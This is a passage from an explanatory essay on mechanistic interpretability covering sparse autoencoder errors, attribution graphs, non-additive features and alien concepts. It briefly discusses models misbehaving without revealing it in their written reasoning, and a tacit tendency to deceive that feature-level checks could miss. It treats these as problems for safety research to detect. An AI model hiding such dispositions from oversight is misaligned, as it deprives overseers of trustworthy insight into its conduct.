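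The error might also come from the encoder, which sets which latents are active and how strongly. If so, choosing better values for the same latents should reduce it. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search procedure, which cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. A poor encoder therefore can't be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Introduced error is still possible, because the search used the same decoder directions and the same number of active latents, and either could cause it.

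### Whether the model needs what is missing

Engels and colleagues found that adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size. But this doesn't prove that the nonlinear error contains features, because restoring any part of an activation brings it closer to what later layers normally receive.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* gives better evidence that the error contains information. This preliminary study looked at how Gemma 2 chooses between singular and plural verbs, using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Copying the error from a prompt with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, pushed the model towards the wrong verb. The error must therefore have carried something specific to the sentence, possibly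 a partial result that later layers would complete. The study did not separate linear from nonlinear error, so it doesn't show which carried the information.

An average can also hide how often an incomplete explanation fails. In the same study, a circuit of about 1,000 parts seemed to account for 83% of the model's performance. On only the prompts where the model was confident, this fell to 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

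### Replacing a whole model

Reconstruction errors have a much greater effect when researchers replace many layers at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with *transcoders*. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input instead of copying an activation. In their cross-layer version, each latent takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

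Substituting these predictions for all the blocks of neurons gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, of which about 88 were active per token, and its average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, but the test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million latents and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

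Small errors can have this effect because they build up. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so the transcoder there receives activations unlike those it was trained on. For example, if each of the model's 17 blocks of neurons independently had a 4% chance of spoiling a correct answer, the answer would stay correct only about half the time.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid the build-up of errors by making a *local* replacement model for each prompt. According to Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, this model adds the reconstruction error back to each of the transcoder's predictions, which restores the original output of every block of neurons. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. The local model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the corrections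 contain everything the transcoder missed.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows how the parts of a local replacement model influence one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Each arrow is labelled with the amount one node adds to another. For example, a latent's total input of 5 might consist of 3 from an earlier latent, 1 from a word in the prompt and 1 from an error node, in which case identified sources would supply 80% of its input.

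Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors account for. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from identified sources, weighted by how much the node affects the output. The replacement score counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes.

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
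| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

In the cross-layer version, 39% of the influence on the output passes through unexplained errors. The score for whole paths is lower than the score for single steps because an error at any step breaks the path. If 80% of the input at each step is identified, the share of unbroken paths after 2.3 steps is about 0.8^2.3, or 0.60, close to the actual 0.61. The same calculation for separate transcoders gives 0.40. The cross-layer version scores much higher mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because it explains more of each step.

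Shorter paths are an advantage only if they reflect what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all concerning Copenhagen, that the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows cross-layer transcoders wrongly replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, in a toy network whose method was known. The output was still right, and common sparsity penalties encouraged the mistake. A high replacement score can therefore partly reflect a misleading account of the computation.

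Ameisen and colleagues also tested their local models by changing a latent and comparing the effects with those in the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Adding the errors back guarantees that a local model matches the original model's output on the original prompt, but not that it responds to changes in the same way.

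### Prompts the graphs cannot explain

Errors can hide almost everything of interest about how a model handles a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led to the refusal.

Other gaps don't appear as errors. When the model was asked what year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph showed that a feature active on the correct option led it to answer "B". The graph didn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because that depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The replacement score doesn't account for this omission, so 0.61 is not the share of the model's behaviour that researchers understand.

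The graphs also need simplifying before people can read them. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the standard simplified version had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Shi and colleagues' September 2026 review also cites a more practical figure, from Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. We can't combine this figure with the others to work out how much of a model remains unexplained, because it measures a share of prompts, while the others measure influence along paths and the variance of activations.

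### Which kind of gap the errors reveal

Error nodes can be derived from known components. Each error is the difference between the model's activations, which are derivable from the model's components, and the transcoder's reconstruction, which is derivable from the transcoder's weights. Broad's archangel could therefore trace the error in the scrambled request back to individual letters. Error nodes look like an explanatory gap, and "pop out of nowhere" as Ameisen and colleagues put it, only because researchers draw the graph with edges leading out of them but none leading in.

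The size of the error also depends on the dictionary. Training an autoencoder on clinical text reduces the error on clinical text without changing the language model. If the model's components couldn't account for the error, a better dictionary shouldn't remove any of it. The evidence therefore supports the view that the error is a gap in our description of the model.

Sparse dictionaries may never explain activations completely. If the floor on unexplained error in Engels and colleagues' curve is real, part of each activation can't be described as a short list of features, however large the dictionary. Another kind of description might capture that part, or there might be no description of it much shorter than the activation values themselves.

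Some leading researchers have stopped making full decomposition their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), co-written by Engels, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real incidents. These reasons for putting other work first don't imply that the unexplained part of a model is impossible to explain.

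## Features that do not combine additively

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up directions, and researchers then try to understand the directions one at a time. This approach assumes that features combine by addition. If some features combine in other ways, they could seem impossible to explain from a network's parts.

A compositional explanation accounts for a whole by what each part contributes and the rule that combines those contributions. The rule doesn't have to be addition, as Broad's example of two taps on the same pipe shows.

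### Three meanings of "compositional"

People make at least three claims when they call a neural network compositional:

- **The network is built from parts.** This is true of every network, since each one consists of weights and known operations.
- **Its representations add up.** This is the linear representation hypothesis.
- **Its concepts combine as words do in a sentence.** "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same words in different roles, and anyone who understands one also understands the other.

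Adding the representations of words doesn't necessarily combine them the way a sentence does. If a network simply added its directions for "John", "loves" and "Mary", it would produce the same activation for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this third kind of combination to challenge neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that arranges symbols according to a grammar guarantees this, but a neural network might learn one thought without the other. They suspected that a network that guaranteed this would only be a new way of building a symbol system.

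Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with a way to store roles in activations, by multiplying each word's vector by the vector for its role. Suppose that John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), and that the lover's role is (1, 0) and the beloved's role is (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a word by every entry of its role gives a small table, and adding the tables for both words gives the sentence:

| | Lover | Beloved |
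|---|---|---|
| **"John loves Mary"**: John | 1 | 0 |
| **"John loves Mary"**: Mary | 0 | 1 |
| **"Mary loves John"**: John | 0 | 1 |
| **"Mary loves John"**: Mary | 1 | 0 |

The two sentences now have different activations, and a later layer can extract the lover from the first column. This shows that a network can represent sentence structure, but not that training will produce such a network. The representation is still a sum, but its terms are products.

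Concepts can also be combined with logical operators such as "or" and "not", which aren't additive. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas described single neurons in image networks with formulas such as "water or river, but not blue". For each neuron, their method searched for the formula that best matched the regions where the neuron was active in a set of labelled images. Such a formula could accurately describe a neuron that seemed to respond to an odd collection of things.

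### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A single direction can represent how much of something there is, but it is a poor fit for the days because the week repeats, so Sunday is next to Monday as well as Saturday.

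Two dimensions could simply hold two separate features, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that excludes this. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that it splits into two smaller features of either of these kinds:

- **Independent features**, where the value of one gives no information about the other. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
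- **Features that are not active together**, such as one for each breed of dog.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. On a circle, a day at angle θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The coordinates aren't independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. The days also don't divide into one group where only the first coordinate is nonzero and another where only the second is. Real activations never fit these definitions perfectly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature is to being reducible.

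Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder latents that had similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score. Few of the other high-scoring groups had an obvious meaning, and the researchers couldn't tell whether irreducible features are rare or their method had missed them.

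The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models used the circle, they moved the activation to another day's position on it and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about that day.

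The circle requires only a small change to the linear representation hypothesis. The formula becomes

h(x) ≈ V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + …

where each f is now a short list of numbers and each V is a table that places the list in a few dimensions of the activation. A weekday contributes cos θ times one fixed direction plus sin θ times another, so the activation is still a sum. But neither number means much by itself. If Monday is at 0°, Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of about 0.62, and only the sine tells them apart. Someone who labelled the two directions separately would miss the weekday.

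### How a model adds six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with months. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. A circular representation suggests that the model would instead move around the circle, as the small networks trained on modular addition do.

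They showed this by copying activations between different kinds of problem. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. If the copied activation had already represented the sum as a position on a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 would have been the same point.

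The original circle was present at the word for the starting month or day, but not at the place where the model combined the two numbers. A circle for the answer appeared only several layers later. The interventions by Engels and colleagues, on closely related models, are therefore good evidence that the circle carries the starting day, but they don't show that a model finds the answer by rotating that circle.

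Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its neurons. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths suited to decimal numbers. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

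Each neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from the activation. For clock problems, one neuron's first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Because the neuron multiplies these factors, we can't explain its output by adding the separate effects of the two inputs. But we can explain it by saying what each factor responds to and that the neuron multiplies them. The layer then adds the outputs of all its neurons. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

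### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously, with times of day falling between the weekdays.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that interpretation and found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate points. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty", while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushes of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

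Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also mostly moved the activation inwards from one of the days rather than around the ring into the space between the two.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven activations by the same amount, so its effect and the weekday's were roughly additive.

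Gupta and colleagues also found that small changes near a weekday had less effect on later layers than small changes between weekdays. This is weaker evidence for seven separate states, because some of the pattern comes from the model's tendency to predict day names. Days are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Still, a smooth curve through seven measured points doesn't show that the model uses the points in between.

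### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) gives a more complete account of a curved feature. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn to count characters, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

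Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the curve's variation, and changing only those six was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A linear probe also predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

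A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart, and a separate dimension for each count would take up too much space. A curve also makes it easier to compare two counts. Suppose, for simplicity, that a count of i characters sits at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and that the line width uses the same scale. For a count of 45 and a width of 50, the angles are 90° and 100°. If an attention head rotates the count by 10°, the two line up, and their dot product is at its maximum of 1. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay along a single direction, the head could only multiply them, and their product would not peak at a particular difference.

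The model does something similar with several attention heads that use different rotations. One of these heads gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but together the heads distinguish the two cases. Later, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular dimensions, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

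Addition produces the curve. Each important head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, but the heads respond to different ranges of the count, so their outputs add up to a curve. The curve is therefore a property of the whole that no single head has, and the heads fully account for it.

The explanation also helped the researchers find a new kind of mistake that the model makes. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which have a special use in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text diverted the attention of these heads, and the model failed to break the line where it should have.

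Gurnee and colleagues first described the count with ten latents, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. That description is also accurate, but it turns one rotation into many interactions between latents, an extra burden they call a "complexity tax". In this case the latents led the researchers to the curve, which gave them a shorter explanation. They had no general method for finding such curves, and the approach is much harder when nobody knows which quantity to look for.

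### Codes that have to be unpeeled

Some networks store information in a way that no fixed set of directions can read. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine symbols and repeat them in order. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and stores all its information about the sequence in a single activation, which it updates after each symbol. The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and stored its position by giving that direction a different strength at each position.

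For example, let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and let the strengths for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA is then

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

In (1.01, 0.1), the larger number is in A's place, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), where B is larger, so the second symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the last symbol is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer to reach the next.

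No linear probe can read the second symbol directly from this code. The two coordinates always add up to 1.11, so the second adds no information to the first. The first coordinate is about 0.1 or 1.1 when the second symbol is A, and about 0 or 1 when it is B. As this coordinate increases, the second symbol alternates B, A, B, A, so no single cutoff separates the A's from the B's.

To see which code each network used, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one or more symbols in its memory without disturbing the others:

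| Neurons in the network | Success when editing separate dimensions for each position | Success when editing the onion code |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks had separate dimensions for each position. The onion edits also worked on them, probably because the edits could reproduce the way those networks store symbols. A successful edit alone therefore doesn't show which code a network uses.

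This is a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature has its own direction. It doesn't rule out explaining a network from its parts, because the activation is still a sum of scaled vectors and only the decoding has to go step by step. Csordás and colleagues built a probe that decodes activations this way, and it recovered the sequences almost perfectly from networks with 64 neurons. They didn't test transformers, and onion codes suit only tasks that use stored items in order.

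Sparse autoencoders can use the same idea. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed one that picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. It still rebuilds the activation by addition, but each choice depends on the earlier ones, so it can find features that a single linear reading misses. On artificial data with general and more specific concepts, it recovered the arrangement of the features better than standard designs.

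### Dispositions that no part represents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a critic's complaint that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful for predicting the program's moves, but the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. The tendency came from many parts of the program working together.

Suppose a chess program chooses whichever move lets its pieces reach the most squares. On an empty board, a queen can reach up to 27 squares and a rook 14, so moves that free the queen tend to score well. The program will often bring out its queen early, although its code contains no instruction about early moves or about queens in particular.

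Dennett's example is a problem for what some researchers call the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, a network's computation consists entirely of features that each have their own direction and a meaning people can understand, so a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Csordás and colleagues credit Lewis Smith, a critic of this view, with distinguishing the strong and weak versions of the linear representation hypothesis. There is considerable evidence that *some* features have their own directions, but it doesn't show that everything a network can do depends on such features.

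We should also expect some tacit knowledge on general grounds, meaning knowledge that a system shows in its behaviour without representing it anywhere. If a network represents the rule for how a knight moves, something in the network still has to apply that rule. If applying it required another represented rule, that rule would need applying too, and so on forever. At some point, the parts must behave correctly without representing a rule for doing so. This argument shows that not everything can be explicit, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's behaviour is tacit.

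Tacit dispositions matter for safety because someone could know all of a model's features and still miss such a disposition. A tendency to deceive might come from many ordinary features and computations, none of which represents deception. The plan to rule out lying by checking every feature would then fail even with a perfect dictionary of features.

The program's habit of bringing its queen out early is still easy to explain from the scoring rule, the ways the pieces move and the starting position. This explanation predicts that the habit will weaken if the program stops counting the queen's squares. The habit isn't a feature in the sense used here, because the program doesn't represent it, but it follows from the program's parts just as a feature would.

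### When concepts fail to combine

Adding features together can cause mistakes. If an image model represents a picture by adding "red", "square", "green" and "circle", it can't distinguish a red square and a green circle from a green square and a red circle. Psychologists and AI researchers call the task of matching properties to objects the binding problem. Smolensky's tensor products would solve it, but a network has to learn something equivalent to them.

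Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, give an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They showed it a picture of a red square and a green circle, and used a heat map to see which areas contributed to the match with a given description. For "a green circle", the map highlighted the green circle. For "a green square", which wasn't in the picture, it highlighted both objects.

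They suspected superposition, and found that pairs of properties that shared more neurons tended to have image representations closer together and easier to confuse. But they describe the correlation as weak and tested only one model. Shared neurons also don't prove superposition, because perpendicular directions share neurons too when they are rotated away from the neuron axes.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, made a stronger test by predicting which combinations a model would get wrong before running it on them. Their hypothesis was that a model confuses concepts whose directions overlap. They estimated the directions a combination would use, added up each one's overlaps with the others, and took the largest total divided by the number of directions:

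interference = the largest value, over all i, of (1/n) × the sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over all j ≠ i

Here a₁ to a_n are the n directions. For two concepts with one direction each and a cosine of 0.6, the interference is 0.3.

Lu and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language with commands such as "jump" and "twice". They left many commands out of training, and the models made more mistakes on those with higher interference. This held for every model that was neither almost always right nor almost always wrong.

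They then asked larger models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those where the model could answer each step separately. They estimated the directions from those separate steps. When they grouped the Llama 3.2 3B questions by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and the model's accuracy was −0.855. Correlations between groups usually look stronger than those between individual questions, but the interference score also helped predict individual failures.

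The method also worked for facts in other languages. Lu and colleagues compared the activation for a fact in English with directions typical of another language, and from this could predict fairly well which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. Chinese was an exception for Qwen 2.5 14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

These results are correlations. A more direct test would move two overlapping directions apart inside a model and see whether the mistake disappears. Still, the results are evidence that failures of combination can be explained, because Lu and colleagues predicted how a whole would fail from measurements of its parts alone.

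### Why "not additive" does not mean "not explicable"

A neuron that multiplies two factors, an attention head that rotates a curve and a network that unpeels an onion code can all be explained by what their parts do and how those parts combine, even though the parts' contributions do not simply add up. These examples contradict the premise that parts can explain a whole only if their contributions are additive. Without that premise, it does not follow that non-additive features leave an explanatory gap.

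Neural networks with the same design all use the same operations, namely multiplications, additions and ReLUs, to combine their parts. Broad would have had reason to suspect emergence if each network instead needed its own rule of combination, which researchers could learn only by studying that network.

Whether a combination is additive can also depend on how we describe it. In the modular addition networks, the same operation can be described as adding the angles of two numbers or as combining the coordinates of the corresponding points on the circle by multiplication.

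Non-additive features may have explanations that are too long for people to use. With 20 features that are each on or off, an additive account of their effect on an output needs only 21 numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting value. Allowing an extra effect for every pair adds 190 more. If every combination could have its own unrelated effect, a full account would need 2²⁰ numbers, or about a million. Studying non-additive features one at a time can therefore miss most of what determines the output.

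Even an extreme failure of additivity can have a short explanation. Suppose an output is 1 when an odd number of 20 features are on, and 0 otherwise. Changing any feature changes the output, and you cannot predict it better than chance from 19 of the features if the last is equally likely to be on or off. No sum of separate effects comes close to predicting this output, even though the one-sentence rule describes it completely. The length of an explanation depends on whether the combinations follow a pattern, which need not be additive.

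### Taking the weights apart instead

Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. In this approach, called parameter decomposition, they write each table of weights as a sum of simpler tables and look for a sum in which only a few tables matter on any one input.

Consider a layer with the weights

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
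| **Output 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Output 2** | 1 | 3 |

These weights are the sum of two simpler tables. The first has a 2 in every position. The second has 1 and −1 in its top row, and −1 and 1 in its bottom row. The second table contributes nothing when the two inputs are equal, and the first contributes nothing when they are opposites, such as 1 and −1. When the layer receives only these two kinds of input, it has two separate mechanisms, although every individual weight takes part in both.

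The tables add up exactly for any activations, so researchers don't have to assume that features are directions or that they combine additively. In principle, researchers could use the method to find the part of a network that rotates a curve without first dividing the curve into many latents.

The first version of the method required too much computation for all but very small networks and was very sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, improved it by randomly weakening the pieces that an input supposedly doesn't need and checking that the output stays the same. The new version was better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy networks, and it worked on models slightly larger and more complex than the first version could handle.

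*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to a language model and uses a harder test. It searches for the combination of removals that would do the most damage, instead of weakening the unneeded pieces at random. This matters because two pieces might cancel out. If one adds 5 to a value and the other subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing and makes them look irrelevant, but removing only one shows that the output depends on the balance between them. The paper also uses the pieces to trace how the model produced its output on particular inputs.

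Parameter decomposition splits a layer's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, but once the results pass through a ReLU or another nonlinear step, the output is generally not the sum of what each piece would produce alone. The split depends on what researchers count as a simple piece and on which inputs they test. Even a successful decomposition gives them only the weights in each piece and the inputs on which it matters, so they still have to work out what each piece does.

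## Features for which people have no concept

However researchers divide up a network, they have to describe the pieces in terms that people understand, and for some pieces people may have no suitable concept. A feature without a description could be in any of these situations:

- **Nobody has looked at it.** A dictionary with 34 million latents has more entries than anyone could study in a lifetime.
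- **People have the concept but haven't connected it with the feature.** Everyone knew what a character count was before Gurnee and colleagues found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- **People need a new concept, which they could learn.** Most people have never thought of a number as a set of positions on five circles, as the modular addition network represents it, but the idea takes only a few minutes to explain.
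- **No person could grasp the concept,** however good the teaching.

Only the last situation would limit what people can understand. Even then, Broad's archangel could derive the feature from the network's components. The gap would still be a gap in description, although no person could ever close it.

### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts that a machine uses with those that people understand. A machine may use some concepts that people don't yet understand but could, with some effort or a good translation. Others may be *alien concepts*, which matter to the model's computation but can't be translated into human terms.

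A concept isn't alien just because people lack it today, since people acquire new concepts over time. Schoolchildren now learn the concept of a gene, which nobody had in 1800.

We can't easily give an example of an alien concept, but we can imagine something close. Suppose that a feature depends on 20 yes-or-no properties of a text and is active for about half of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. A computer could list them all, and anyone could look up a particular case, but nobody can see what the active combinations have in common. If they have nothing in common, there is no concept to understand, and the network is unlikely to have learned such an arbitrary list. For the concept to be alien, the combinations must follow a pattern that helps the network but that people can't understand.

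### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the claim that people can understand such systems the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It has two versions, both limited to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class":

- **Strong.** People can understand everything that is important for the intelligence's behaviour.
- **Weak.** People can understand most of its important behaviour.

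They offer the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version, because researchers can't explain a model to people if people can't understand most of what matters in it. They ask others to state the principle precisely and then prove or refute it.

The principle will be difficult to state precisely. Nobody has defined the complexity class, and if it meant "the intelligences that people can understand", the principle would be true by definition. "Most" is also unclear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by variance explained, but a small share of the variance in a model's activations can have a large effect on its output.

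The case for the principle comes from an analogy with computers, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, if it has enough memory and time. If explanation works the same way, a mind that can understand explanations at all might be able to understand any explanation, and a more powerful mind would only be faster and remember more. People could then make up the difference with notes, computers and patience. They already do this in mathematics, where written proofs let them follow arguments too long to remember.

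The analogy's weak point is the step from computing to understanding, because being able to run any program doesn't guarantee understanding it. Someone can go through every multiplication in the modular addition network without noticing a circle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open what universality would mean for explanations.

The case against the principle rests on people's limited memory, speed and attention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge these limits, and also that the strong version of the principle assumes enough time, good tools and concise explanations. But someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through only about 2.2 billion words in 50 years, so no single reader could finish an explanation of 100 billion words, even if every sentence were clear. If some features are irreducible, they may not have concise explanations either.

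Teams can share the work of understanding something complex, as engineers do with jet engines, but a single idea is harder to divide than a set of facts. If grasping a concept required considering 1,000 conditions together, none of 100 people who each considered ten of them would grasp it.

It would also be hard to prove that a particular concept is alien. If people failed to learn it, they might only have been taught badly. Chemists' failure to deduce the properties of salt similarly didn't show that nobody could. One could try to prove that the concept has no short description, but no general method can calculate the length of the shortest one. For now, the most useful evidence comes from attempts to teach people concepts that a machine has and they don't.

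### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent words for such concepts. It assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That label encourages people to assume the neuron responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind them that there are probably differences still to find.

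New words also help people find the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little information. Words that stay in use are usually somewhere in between. People can also combine them, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

One objection to inventing new words is that people can describe anything new with a longer phrase. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that every concept may have such a description, but they think many would be too cumbersome to use. That is a good reason to invent words. But a concept that can be described at length in ordinary language isn't alien, so the lack of a word for it isn't a deep obstacle.

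Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Some evidence of overlap comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many close matches between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that machines that surpass people will probably widen the gap again. They add that people still can't make sense of some existing behaviour, such as when changing one seemingly meaningless word in a prompt completely changes a model's answer.

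### Training a new word

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a token to a model and trained only the embedding of that token, leaving every other weight fixed. To teach the model a word for one-sentence answers, for instance, they proceeded as follows:

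1. They collected questions with one-sentence answers, along with the longer answers that the model would normally give.
2. They added a request to each question, "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap.
3. They used gradient descent to adjust the new embedding until the model favoured the one-sentence answers over its usual ones.

They did this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, for seven concepts that included flattery and wrong answers. They scored each new word by how far it moved the model from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples:

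share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, compared with 1.2 for the examples. The new word closed 98% of this gap, so answers produced with it averaged about two sentences. The average across the seven concepts was 92%, although the word for long answers closed only 36%.

The method changes very few numbers. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated it on another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Each word required training 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for the usual kind of fine-tuning they tested. Since the rest of the model stays the same, training a new word can only draw out abilities the model already has.

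### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to describe its new words, although its training had included no descriptions of them. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

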